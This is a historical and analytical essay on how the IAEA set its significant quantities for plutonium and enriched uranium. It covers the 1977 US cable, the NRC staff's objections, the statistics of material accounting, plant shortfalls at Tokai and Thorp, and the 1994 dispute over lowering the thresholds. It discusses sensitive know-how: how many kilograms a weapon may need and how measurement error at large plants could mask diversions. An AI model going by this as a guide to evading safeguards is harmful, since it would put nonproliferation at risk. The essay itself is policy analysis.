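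There is no public record of how SAGSI's members arrived at 8 kg and 25 kg. SAGSI's reports are confidential to the director general and his staff, and Carlson says that by long-standing policy the staff do not share them even with the Board or member states. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has withheld the last 27 pages of Bennett's 41-page briefing. The best surviving evidence of what officials were arguing about at the time comes from the American side.

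### The cable of October 1977

During 1977 officials from four US agencies met informally to work out advice for Bennett. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), then a separate agency, did most of the drafting. It meant to have a statement of US views ready for SAGSI's meeting on September 28 but missed the date. The State Department sent the text on October 23 as cable 254712, two days before American officials were due to begin talks in Europe about inspections there.

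*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a memorandum to the NRC's commissioners, included a copy of the cable. Shea and Smith ran the NRC offices for international programs and for nuclear material safety and safeguards.

The drafters wanted the IAEA to be able to detect the loss, anywhere in a country over one year, of 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in more highly enriched uranium. For uranium containing both isotopes, they counted each kilogram of uranium-235 as 8/25 of a kilogram of uranium-233.

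For less enriched uranium they proposed 75 kg of uranium-235, and added that 100 kg "would also be acceptable". Since they would accept a figure a third higher, the 75 kg is unlikely to have come from a precise calculation. In either case the total weight of uranium could not exceed 20 tonnes. The drafters explained that a country could already exempt that amount of depleted uranium from safeguards. They also chose 20 tonnes for thorium.

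They also specified how reliable detection should be. If a country diverted one of these amounts of plutonium or the more highly enriched uranium during a year, the IAEA should have a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting it. For less enriched uranium and thorium, a 90 percent chance was enough. The chance of wrongly concluding that a country had diverted material should be 1 to 5 percent. For plutonium and the more highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel, the drafters wanted surveillance that could detect the removal of such an amount within a week.

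The cable differs most from the eventual rules in dividing uranium at 10 percent enrichment. Its drafters were prepared to accept 20 percent, but understood that the IAEA had "practical problems" in making distinctions at that level, which the cable does not specify. They opposed a separate middle category starting at 10 percent. They described their amounts of plutonium and of uranium above the boundary as of "direct utility in an explosive device", and said that uranium below it would need further processing.

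This classification put uranium at 15 percent with bomb material, consistent with the boundary in the 1954 memorandum. Edwin Lyman cited the cable decades later in the dispute over reactor fuel just under 20 percent. But the drafters offered the 20 percent alternative in the same paragraph. They seem to have regarded 10 percent as the better line and 20 percent as acceptable, and they gave no estimate in the text of how much the higher line would reduce security.

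### The NRC staff's objections

The State Department had sent the cable without the NRC's clearance. On February 14, 1978, Shea and Smith told the commissioners how this had happened and enclosed their staff's criticisms. They said that "no formal study or analyses had been conducted" to arrive at the criteria. Nor had anyone rigorously checked that the criteria were consistent with each other. At a meeting on October 7, the NRC's safeguards office had suggested a report to support them. The other agencies apparently thought there was no time, because they wanted an American position on record before the talks in Europe.

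Shea and Smith had a grievance because ACDA had rejected several of the NRC's major comments, so it is reasonable to discount their statement somewhat. But NRC officials had sat in the group that developed the criteria and were in a position to know whether a study existed. Shea and Smith's statement applies only to the American criteria, so it does not show that SAGSI worked without analysis. The Swedish study also gave the two main numbers some technical basis, even if nobody in Washington had re-examined it.

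The staff first questioned whether anybody could meet the goals. They thought that the amounts would be difficult to detect across a whole country with a large nuclear industry, such as the United States, and that the plutonium goal might be impossible to meet in any country with a reprocessing plant that could handle 100 tonnes or more of fuel a year. They gave no calculation, but a rough one is easy to make. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1 percent plutonium, according to Cochran, so 100 tonnes contain about a tonne of it. In its booklet of the early 1980s, the IAEA put measurement uncertainty at large plants at about 1 percent of the material. One percent of a tonne is 10 kg, more than the 8 kg that inspectors were supposed to detect.

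The cable had anticipated this complaint. It said that nobody should redefine the goals merely to match what inspectors could currently do, because the shortfall would show where the IAEA needed more money and research. The NRC staff agreed that a goal should be a target to work toward, but wanted some foreseeable means of reaching it within a reasonable time. They warned that governments might become reluctant to set any other goals if the first set proved impractical.

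ACDA and the NRC staff disagreed about what a threshold is for. ACDA based the number on the danger and accepted that inspectors would sometimes fail to meet it. The NRC staff wanted the number to take some account of the limits of the instruments, which would make it easier to meet but mean it no longer described the danger alone. The IAEA later treated the 8 kg as a general detection goal and set a separate, achievable target for each plant.

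The staff also worried that a goal of 8 kg might suggest that a country could divert smaller amounts "without any safeguards concern". They considered repeated small diversions a serious matter. They saw a related problem in the cable's rules for individual plants, which could imply that a plant holding less than a goal quantity needed no inspection. ACDA's drafters had in fact suggested a lower limit for plants with little material, to avoid wasting effort on them.

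The staff still thought fixed amounts were useful for deciding how often to inspect a plant, when to station inspectors there continuously, and which countries to report to the Board. But inspectors did not need a goal quantity to check flows of material or to investigate differences between the books and the measured stock. A small loss would show up in these checks, so the staff thought the threshold should not have limited what inspectors looked into.

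The comments on less enriched uranium are harder to reconcile. The staff called 75 to 100 kg "disproportionately small" next to the 25 kg set for more highly enriched uranium. They argued that 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could go directly into a weapon, while no quantity of the less enriched kind could. A ratio of three or four to one seemed too low for that difference, so either the 75 to 100 kg threshold was too small or the 25 kg threshold was too large. They also asked why the cable set a lower detection probability for less enriched uranium, since the larger quantity presumably already allowed for the lower danger.

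That argument is reasonable if the line is at 10 percent, where the cable had put it. But in the same comments, the staff recommended moving the line to 20 percent, because American domestic rules already used that figure and the cable included no rationale for departing from them. They qualified this argument with the words "in the absence of any additional information". They did not say that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent was safe. Yet once the line moved, their statement that less enriched uranium was unusable "in any quantity" would cover that material too. This conflicted with the 1954 memorandum, and the staff did not discuss the conflict.

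### Where each number came from

The IAEA ended up with values very close to those in the cable:

| | UN annex, 1967 | US cable, 1977 | IAEA's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | About 8 kg, 95 percent plutonium-239 | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | No figure | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | About 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Where that category begins | No line | 10 percent (20 acceptable) | 20 percent |
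| Less enriched uranium | No figure | 75 kg of uranium-235 (100 acceptable) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | No figure | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium have the clearest origin, because the IAEA stated it. In the booklet, the agency lists them as "threshold amounts" for a single explosive device and cites the 1967 UN report. It says it set the SQs for direct-use material to match these amounts in weight, "though not exactly in composition". So the popular reading of an SQ as material for one bomb, which Moore criticizes, is close to how the agency arrived at the figure.

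The booklet also adds two conditions that the UN annex does not contain. The first is that the threshold amounts include the material that a country would unavoidably lose in manufacturing. The UN experts had written of the uranium required "for the production of one nuclear warhead", which might include losses, but they did not say so. Either the Swedish study had already allowed for losses, or the IAEA later interpreted the figures as including them.

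The other condition concerns skill. According to a footnote in the booklet, established nuclear powers have sophisticated techniques that can significantly reduce the amount, but these are "special cases that need not be considered here". The SQ is therefore based on a country making a first, unsophisticated weapon and losing some material along the way. That is a fair assumption about a newcomer in 1967, but much less obviously fair about one that has had decades to learn, which is part of the later case that the values are too high. The booklet's main text describes the threshold less carefully, as the quantity "needed to make even a single nuclear explosive device", and a reader who skips the footnote will naturally take that as a minimum.

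The difference in composition is larger than the IAEA's wording suggests. The UN experts estimated the cost of warheads made from weapons-grade material. At 90 to 95 percent enrichment, 25 kg of uranium contains 22.5 to 23.75 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA rounded this up to 25 kg of uranium-235 and applied it to all uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. It also extended the figure for nearly pure plutonium-239 to almost any mix of plutonium isotopes. Both steps simplify accounting, because an inspector can add up material of different grades. Neither step has support in the UN annex, and the experts did not consider a warhead made from 20 percent enriched uranium there.

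The IAEA also attributes its threshold amount of 8 kg for uranium-233 to the UN report, but the report's annex on warhead costs leaves out uranium-233 because nobody was known to have used it in a nuclear explosive. Someone must have chosen this figure separately, perhaps by treating uranium-233 as equivalent to plutonium.

Several of the remaining values seem to have been chosen for administrative convenience. The cable explicitly takes its 20-tonne limit from an exemption rule, and 20 tonnes is also the IAEA's SQ for depleted uranium. The exception for plutonium with more than 80 percent plutonium-238 follows another exemption. The 75 kg for low-enriched uranium is, as the IAEA notes, the amount of uranium-235 in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. It is also exactly three times the 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, and the cable uses a factor of three in its formula for mixtures. Either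 relationship could have produced the number, or both could be coincidences that made it easy to accept.

### Technical advice and negotiation

The cable and the IAEA's table agree closely, but the dates do not establish that Washington chose the numbers and SAGSI approved them. The cable arrived too late for SAGSI's September meeting, and SAGSI delivered its values in the same year. The two main figures had been public since 1967, so Washington and SAGSI could both have taken them from the UN report. Some of the cable's wording, such as its acceptance of 100 kg and its rejection of a middle category, reads like a response to proposals already circulating.

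Still, American officials were certainly trying to influence the result. Shea and Smith's *Draft Action Plan to Strengthen IAEA Safeguards* (1978), a memorandum to the commissioners dated March 1, encloses an interagency draft from January. The draft proposed consulting selected governments and using "fora such as SAGSI" to win wider acceptance of "US-favored criteria". It also called for regular reviews to keep the criteria on a firm technical basis, but the commissioners learned the month after the memorandum that no formal study supported them.

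By June, the United States had been presenting its views to the IAEA for two years. In October 1977 it had also given them to Euratom and to Australia, Canada, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union. According to an interagency plan enclosed in *Information Regarding Staff's Efforts to Obtain Information on Implementation of International Safeguards* (Gossick, 1978), SAGSI's recent conclusions included "some but not all" of these views. Gossick, the NRC's executive director for operations, did not say which ones.

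The 10 percent boundary was one American preference that was not adopted. No available document explains why. The NRC staff's argument from consistency would have appealed to other officials too, since foreign governments already knew the 20 percent line from American supply agreements. The IAEA adopted 20 percent despite the "practical problems" it reportedly had at that level. SAGSI's closed files may contain a technical reason, but the public record contains only reasons of convenience and custom.

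The IAEA says in its booklet that the SQ and the other detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", and that policy has to play a part in choosing them. It described the goals as provisional when it presented them to the Board in its report on safeguards in 1977.

In 1980 the IAEA published its first safeguards glossary, which gave governments and plant operators a common set of definitions. The agency still uses the 8 kg and 25 kg values today, although a booklet written after mid-1982 still described them as temporary, for use until the agency developed goals that made inspections more effective and efficient.

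## From 1980: how the quantities drive inspections

The 8 kg and 25 kg figures defined how large a loss was "significant". The agency still had to decide how soon it must detect a loss for the detection to be "timely". It also had to work out how an inspector could tell that 8 kg of plutonium was missing from a plant that handles tonnes of it, which was much harder.

### How much and how soon

Under the IAEA's Safeguards Criteria, the inspection goal for a plant has two parts, and both use the SQ. For the quantity goal, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more over a material balance period, the time between two full stocktakings (usually a year). This goal covers slow diversion, where a government removes small amounts that add up to one SQ.

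The timeliness goal covers an abrupt diversion, in which one SQ disappears in a single action. A yearly stocktaking could find such a loss too late, so inspectors also make shorter checks during the year. How often they need to do so depends on how long a state would take to convert the material into metal weapon components. The IAEA's estimates of these conversion times assume that the state has prepared everything else in advance. The IAEA gave the matching detection intervals in its 2001 glossary:

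| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The 20 percent line therefore affects how long inspectors have to detect a loss, as well as the amount. They have a year to detect the loss of one SQ of unirradiated uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, but a month if it is enriched to 20 percent.

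The glossary says detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time, but for metal the goal is three or four times longer. Cochran found this puzzling. He also thought a month was far too short for the next stage, since it would take longer than that just for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the UN Security Council. In practice, he wrote, limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. The agency may also extend the intervals between inspections in a country where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material.

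### Counting items

At a power reactor or a storage site, nuclear material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, that an inspector can count. The count should match the books exactly, and any difference, however small the amount, is a problem that somebody has to investigate. About two spent fuel assemblies from a pressurized-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, contain one SQ of plutonium (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). A single missing assembly would contain only about half an SQ, but inspectors would still have to find out where it went.

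The SQ matters here because inspectors cannot measure every item. They work out how many to check from this formula in the IAEA's glossary:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, and β is the chance the agency is willing to accept of missing a diversion. D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain one SQ.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg. An inspector has to check 44 cans for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of those four, 16 for a 50 percent chance, and 6 for a 20 percent chance. These three probabilities are the agency's standard "high", "medium" and "low" levels. If the SQ were 4 kg, the state would need to empty only two cans, and the inspector would have to check 69 for the same 90 percent chance. A smaller SQ therefore means more work for inspectors even where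 counting is easy, which is one practical obstacle to the later proposals to lower it.

### Measuring liquids and powders

Counting does not work at plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid, gas or powder. These include enrichment plants, factories that make fuel, and reprocessing plants. Here inspectors rely on material accounting, which works like a shop's stocktaking:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

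MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The part in brackets is the amount the plant should hold according to its books, and the closing stock is the amount the operator measures there.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,900 kg, and measures 390 kg at the end. By its records it should have 400 kg, so its MUF is 10 kg, which is more than one SQ.

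A MUF of 10 kg of plutonium can arise without anyone taking material, because every figure in the calculation is a measurement with some error, and some plutonium always stays behind in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. At a bulk plant, a MUF of exactly zero would be a coincidence. MUF can also be negative, when the plant seems to have gained material.

Inspectors have to judge whether the shortfall is larger than measurement error would explain. The IAEA publishes the error it expects at each type of plant, as a share of the material: 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel, and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. It expects 4 percent for scrap and 25 percent for waste. For 8,000 kg of plutonium at a reprocessing plant, the expected error is 80 kg, or ten SQs, so a shortfall of 10 kg is almost no evidence that material is missing.

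### False alarms and missed losses

Inspectors have to choose how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If they set the level low, they will often accuse an honest operator, but if they set it high, they will miss real losses. The false alarm probability is the chance that they accuse an honest operator, and the detection probability is the chance that they notice a real loss of a given size.

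The IAEA keeps false alarms rare, because each one leads to an investigation. In its 2001 glossary, it put the usual limit at 5 percent or less, and it gives 1 percent as an example in the 2022 edition. For the plant with an error of 80 kg, a 5 percent limit puts the alarm level at a shortfall of about 132 kg. A 1 percent limit raises it to about 186 kg. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chances of an alarm are:

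| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm (5 percent limit) | Chance of an alarm (1 percent limit) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| 8 kg (1 SQ) | 6 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 80 kg (10 SQs) | 26 percent | 9 percent |
| 263 kg (33 SQs) | 95 percent | 83 percent |

The loss of one SQ barely changes the odds of an alarm. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false alarm rate would require a total error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the plant's throughput, which is less than one-thirtieth of the error the IAEA expects.

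### Miller's analysis

Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group. As Lyman recounts, Miller examined Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho, which would reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. One SQ was about 0.1 percent of the plutonium the plant would process each year, and the expected error was ten times that amount.

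Miller used the IAEA's formula for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect. It multiplies the plant's throughput by its relative error and by 3.29, the factor for a 95 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent false alarm rate. For Rokkasho, with one stocktaking a year, the result was 246 kg, or more than 30 SQs. This implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg, slightly less than in the example above.

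The IAEA knew about the gap. For individual plants, it had been using a relaxed standard, the accountancy verification goal, which it based on what instruments could detect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had wanted something similar in 1978. But the IAEA left the relaxed standard out of the criteria it issued in 1991. Some people saw this as a move to stricter accounting, while Lyman suspected that it served to hide how poor the accounting was. Either reading is possible, because dropping the relaxed standard did not improve the instruments.

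Miller thought the IAEA should treat its detection goals as performance criteria and consider a plant not effectively safeguarded if inspectors could not meet them there. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came close to the same view in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). It found that conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year at plants processing much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel. If other methods could not make up the difference, it wrote, the IAEA would have to admit that it could not safeguard a large plant to the standard it applied at smaller ones. Miller sat on the study's advisory panel, so its support for his view is not wholly independent, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

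The 1 percent error is the weakest input. The IAEA derived it from operating experience in the 1970s and describes it as achievable in normal operation, so a modern plant may do better. The figure was the same in 1990, 2001 and 2022. But even at a plant with an error of 0.3 percent, a loss would have to reach about 79 kg, or nearly ten SQs, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing it.

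### Plutonium in the glove boxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, had a real shortfall of more than one SQ. The factory started up in 1988 and made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Workers handled the powder inside sealed glove boxes, where some of it stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks and corners. This leftover material is called hold-up.

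The operator, PNC, worked with experts from Los Alamos to build a system that could measure the hold-up without opening the equipment. The system's overall uncertainty was about 15 percent. By 1994, according to Lyman, the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, or between eight and nine SQs. Fifteen percent of that is about 10 kg, which is more than one SQ. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the measurement could not rule out that somebody had removed one SQ.

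The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the glove boxes open, take out the powder and analyze it directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant down, recovered the plutonium and installed new equipment, all of which cost $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had evidently been in the plant all along, but the amount still unaccounted for could have been more than one SQ.

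Lyman believes that governments should forbid plants of this kind unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance of detecting any significant diversion, and he chose his cases to support that view. But the neighboring reprocessing plant had a similar problem on a larger scale. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that, since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than estimated in the spent fuel it received. A few months later the government attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding, and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg unexplained, more than seven SQs. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and cladding is hard to measure.

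### Goal, trigger and guarantee

One SQ is a planning goal and has also been a trigger for investigation. The IAEA's 2001 glossary classified any discrepancy of one SQ or more as a possible anomaly, meaning a sign that might point to diversion. Inspectors had to resolve such anomalies in a timely manner before the agency could count its inspection goal as fully attained.

At a large bulk plant with an error of 80 kg, an honest operator would set off that trigger in almost half of all years by showing a shortfall of 8 kg or more. This may be why the IAEA dropped the number from the definition in its 2022 edition. The trigger is now a "significant inventory difference" that statisticians find when they evaluate the plant's accounts. That is more sensible, but it also lets a plant with poor measurements have a larger shortfall before anyone has to explain it.

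Inspectors may miss a loss of several SQs at a large plant, and the IAEA does not officially treat a loss of less than one SQ as harmless. It adds up MUF over several years to look for trends. It may also treat the sudden removal of less than one SQ as an abrupt diversion if the amount is a large fraction of what the plant holds.

### Seals, cameras and faster accounts

Defenders of safeguards reply that accounting is only one of the inspectors' tools. A diverter has to move the plutonium as well as hide its loss in the accounts. Cameras may record the movement, a broken seal may reveal it, and inspectors who have checked a plant's design know where its exits and pipes are. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that judging safeguards only by the precision of the measurements underestimates them, but it also found that the contribution of the other tools was very difficult to quantify.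 Inspectors can calculate that accounting has a 6 percent chance of catching the loss of one SQ, but they can't show by a similar calculation that cameras raise that chance to 90 percent.

These tools also work best when the IAEA is involved from the start. In a plant that is already running, inspectors cannot check pipes buried in concrete or install instruments in areas that have become too radioactive to enter. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* concluded that inspectors at such plants would have to accept compromises.

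Another reply is to close the accounts more often, a practice called near-real-time accounting. The plant in the example handles about 154 kg of plutonium in a week. One percent of that is about 1.5 kg, small enough for a sudden loss of 8 kg to stand out. Miller himself showed that weekly stocktakings could detect an abrupt diversion of one SQ at a large plant. They help less against a slow diversion, because a scale that reads slightly wrong one week will probably read wrong the next, and repeating the measurement does not remove that kind of error.

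Weekly stocktaking is also impractical, since emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Operators must instead estimate the material inside running equipment, and the method is only as accurate as those estimates. In 2001, officials of the British company BNFL and of Euratom reported that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at Thorp, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. In 2005, BNFL discovered that a broken pipe there had been leaking for about nine months. The spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 SQs.

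Nobody had diverted the plutonium at Thorp, and the safeguards staff gave the first warning, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. But they noticed the discrepancy only eight months after the leak began, although the timeliness goal for plutonium was one month. BNFL later explained in its review that its accounting system was not designed to track material in closer to real time. As Lyman pointed out, this is hard to reconcile with what BNFL officials had reported in 2001.

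Rokkasho was supposed to do better, because the IAEA, Japan and the operator had been developing its safeguards since the early 1990s. Members of the team called the "open and full cooperation" of everyone involved the most important reason for their success. Lyman saw this reliance on cooperation as a weakness, because safeguards matter most in a country that does not cooperate. The IAEA also shared a laboratory with the operator to save money. By 2005, Lyman had seen no report claiming that the plant's safeguards could meet the detection goals.

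Better methods have been available in theory for decades. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas (NPPP, 2014) blamed the failure to adopt them on cost, national concerns about sovereignty, and the nuclear industry's opposition to intrusive inspections.

### Planning around a whole country

The largest change in safeguards since 1980 came about because inspectors learned, after the Gulf War of 1991, that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear activities. Better accounting at the declared plants would not have revealed it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding undeclared plants was probably more important than making small improvements to safeguards at declared ones, but warned that letting those safeguards deteriorate would make diversion more attractive.

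The IAEA therefore began to consider each country as a whole, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004. Its analysts choose the inspections that would best cover a country's possible routes to a weapon, including secret plants. In a country under full NPT safeguards, inspectors aim to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else. The old quantity goal covered only the first aim and part of the second.

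Tailored plans give the agency more discretion than the old uniform criteria did, and several governments questioned this approach at the Board's meetings in September 2013. After six technical meetings with member states, the IAEA responded in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It promised uniform procedures and no new obligations, and said that material accounting would remain "at the core" of safeguards. It argued that tailored plans let inspectors pursue technical objectives instead of "mechanistically" carrying out a list of activities. At the time, 53 countries had such plans. The IAEA (2025) noted that its General Conference had welcomed the 2014 clarifications, and it was still developing tailored plans.

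The SQ remained the unit of planning after this change. Each country's plan sets performance targets. The example in the IAEA's glossary is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain time. The agency can adjust the probability and the time for each country, but the amount is the same for all of them.

The timeliness goals are also still in use. Inspectors stopped work in Iran when Israel attacked its nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025. On July 30 the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's goal was to detect the diversion of one SQ of HEU within one month, so verification was overdue. The agency's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes such goals as performance targets. Missing the deadline meant that the IAEA was losing its ability to give assurance that Iran hadn't diverted material, though it did not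 show that Iran had. The agency warned that this risk would grow the longer its inspectors stayed away.

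## 1990 to 2026: the case that the quantities are too large

In the summer of 1994, German authorities seized several batches of nuclear material that they believed smugglers had brought out of Russia. One of the deals they broke up reportedly involved 4 kg of weapon-usable plutonium, half of one SQ, priced at $250 million. On August 18 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with its own nuclear analysts, wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix. It asked him to cut the SQs for direct-use material to about an eighth of their existing values.

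Thomas Cochran, the physicist who later wrote about the IAEA's detection times, signed the letter with his colleague Christopher Paine. They released a technical report four days later and revised it the following spring. The revised version, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), called the IAEA's values "technically indefensible" and proposed 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and 3 kg of uranium-235 for HEU.

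### The critics' argument

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. It was one of the first nuclear weapons, so a beginner's finished weapon can evidently contain less than the IAEA's figure of 8 kg. The NRDC took the other 2 kg or so to be an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. Cochran and Paine thought it imprudent to raise a threshold for that reason, because much of the lost material can be recovered.

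Critics of the quantities could also cite an official statement. US classification policy had begun to allow government weapons experts to acknowledge that a weapon can contain as little as 4 kg of plutonium. The statement came without its reasoning. As the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002) explains, a fact can be declassified while the documents behind it stay closed. The statement therefore establishes that a weapon with 4 kg is possible, but not whether 4 kg is the minimum or whether a newcomer could build a weapon with so little.

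In its booklet, the IAEA had dismissed smaller amounts as "special cases" that only established nuclear powers could achieve. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known the relevant techniques by the early 1950s and that much of this knowledge had since been published. Safeguards also apply to industrial countries with skilled engineers, such as Japan and Germany. Cochran and Paine argued that because the same threshold applies to every country, it has to suit the most capable ones. They also wanted it to be well below the amount needed for one weapon, because a government could take a little material from each of several plants.

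The case against 8 kg seems to me stronger than the case for 1 kg.

The 4 kg figure has official backing. Cochran based the 1 kg figure on his own calculations, his reading of government documents, and conversations with weapons experts who would not let him name them.

The phrase "cannot be excluded" in the IAEA's definition also supports the critics. Once American officials could say that 4 kg was enough, nobody could exclude a weapon made from 4 kg, let alone 7 kg. Defenders of the 8 kg figure must also assume, as the IAEA official Thomas Shea stated in 1992, that the values relate to a first weapon made by a state that has none. That assumption partly answers the critics, but the Nagasaki bomb was also an early design, and it used less than 8 kg.

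Cochran and Paine described the SQ as the minimum amount for a weapon, a reading that Moore later set out to correct. Part of their charge of technical error therefore rests on a misreading of the definition. The mistake was partly excusable, since the agency itself had defined its threshold amounts as the approximate quantity "required for a single nuclear device".

They illustrated the effect of a lower SQ with a hypothetical small factory making plutonium fuel, much like the one at Tokai. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium seems to stay behind in the equipment, and the operator can measure this hold-up to within about 10 percent. After five years the hold-up is 75 kg and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to one SQ, so the IAEA starts to worry. If the SQ were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out four years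 sooner. By the same arithmetic, an SQ of 4 kg would force the clean-out in the third year.

The amount of plutonium assumed per bomb also affected estimates of other countries' arsenals. The CIA believed that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs by the usual rule of thumb. The NRDC said that with better techniques the same plutonium might make five or more.

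### The agency's two answers

In the agency's first response, its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the IAEA had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." He said the 121 members preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors covering some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries, and he thought lower thresholds could easily double that amount.

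Bruno Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, sent the formal reply on September 13. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, but wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly. Each time, it had weighed the mass and isotopic composition of the material, the availability of weapons technology, and the cost of safeguards, and had found "not sufficient justification" for a change. The agency thus considered cost, although the definition of an SQ does not mention it. Pellaud's reply was consistent with what Kyd had told the newspaper.

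Pellaud also made a technical argument, that the chance of detecting a diversion is a continuum and not a step function, so inspectors have some chance of noticing the loss of any amount. In the store described earlier, with 100 cans of 2 kg each, an inspector who checks 44 cans has a 90 percent chance of noticing the loss of four cans (8 kg), about a 69 percent chance of noticing the loss of two, and a 44 percent chance of noticing the loss of one. Pellaud was therefore right that protection continues below the threshold for countable items. His argument offers little reassurance about a large reprocessing plant, where measurement error can hide the loss of several SQs.

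The IAEA was still using a version of this defense in 2021. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington group, had just called the SQs "dangerously obsolete". Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* quoted Fredrik Dahl, the agency's head of media, as replying that its methods allowed it to detect the diversion of less than one SQ in time. If inspectors could do that reliably everywhere, lowering the official figure would cost very little, contrary to Kyd's warning about the budget. Both statements can be true only if detection below one SQ is less certain than the agency's standard for a whole one requires.

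### Other reactions in 1994

Several weapons experts wanted a lower number without endorsing 1 kg. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, told the *New York Times* that the plutonium SQ should fall to 4 kg, or perhaps somewhat less, if it was meant to represent a hazardous amount. William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory thought a reduction, whether to 4 kg, 2 kg or 1 kg, probably made sense if it was economically feasible.

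J. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos division head, vehemently disagreed. He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less material but said it was not clear that terrorists could, and he called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". Mark did not generally play down such risks, and had told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons. But safeguards are meant to catch governments, so his doubts about terrorists are a weak reason to keep the threshold high.

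The nuclear industry suspected another motive. Marilyn Meigs, an official at BNFL's American subsidiary, said the NRDC's hidden agenda was to shut down reprocessing. She predicted that companies would have to refit factories, trucks, planes and trains to measure smaller amounts, at a cost nobody would pay. Cochran said openly that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce. That view helps explain why he was untroubled by the prospect that some plants could never meet his figures, but it does not make the figures wrong.

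Meigs added that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. That record is fairly good evidence about reactors and stores, where inspectors can count what is there, but much weaker evidence about large bulk plants, because a loss of one SQ there would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Lower numbers for theft

Critics often point out that the United States guards much smaller amounts at home. Cochran and Paine listed the American thresholds as they stood in 1995. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security to anyone holding 5,000 grams or more by this formula:

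grams of uranium-235 (in HEU) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

For a single material, that comes to 5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium. The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, also took the material's form into account:

| | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| Strictest US protection, commercial plants | 2 kg | 5 kg |
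| Strictest US protection, Energy Department, metal and directly convertible material | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Strictest US protection, Energy Department, other high-grade forms such as oxides | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Cochran and Paine's proposed SQ | 1 kg | 3 kg |

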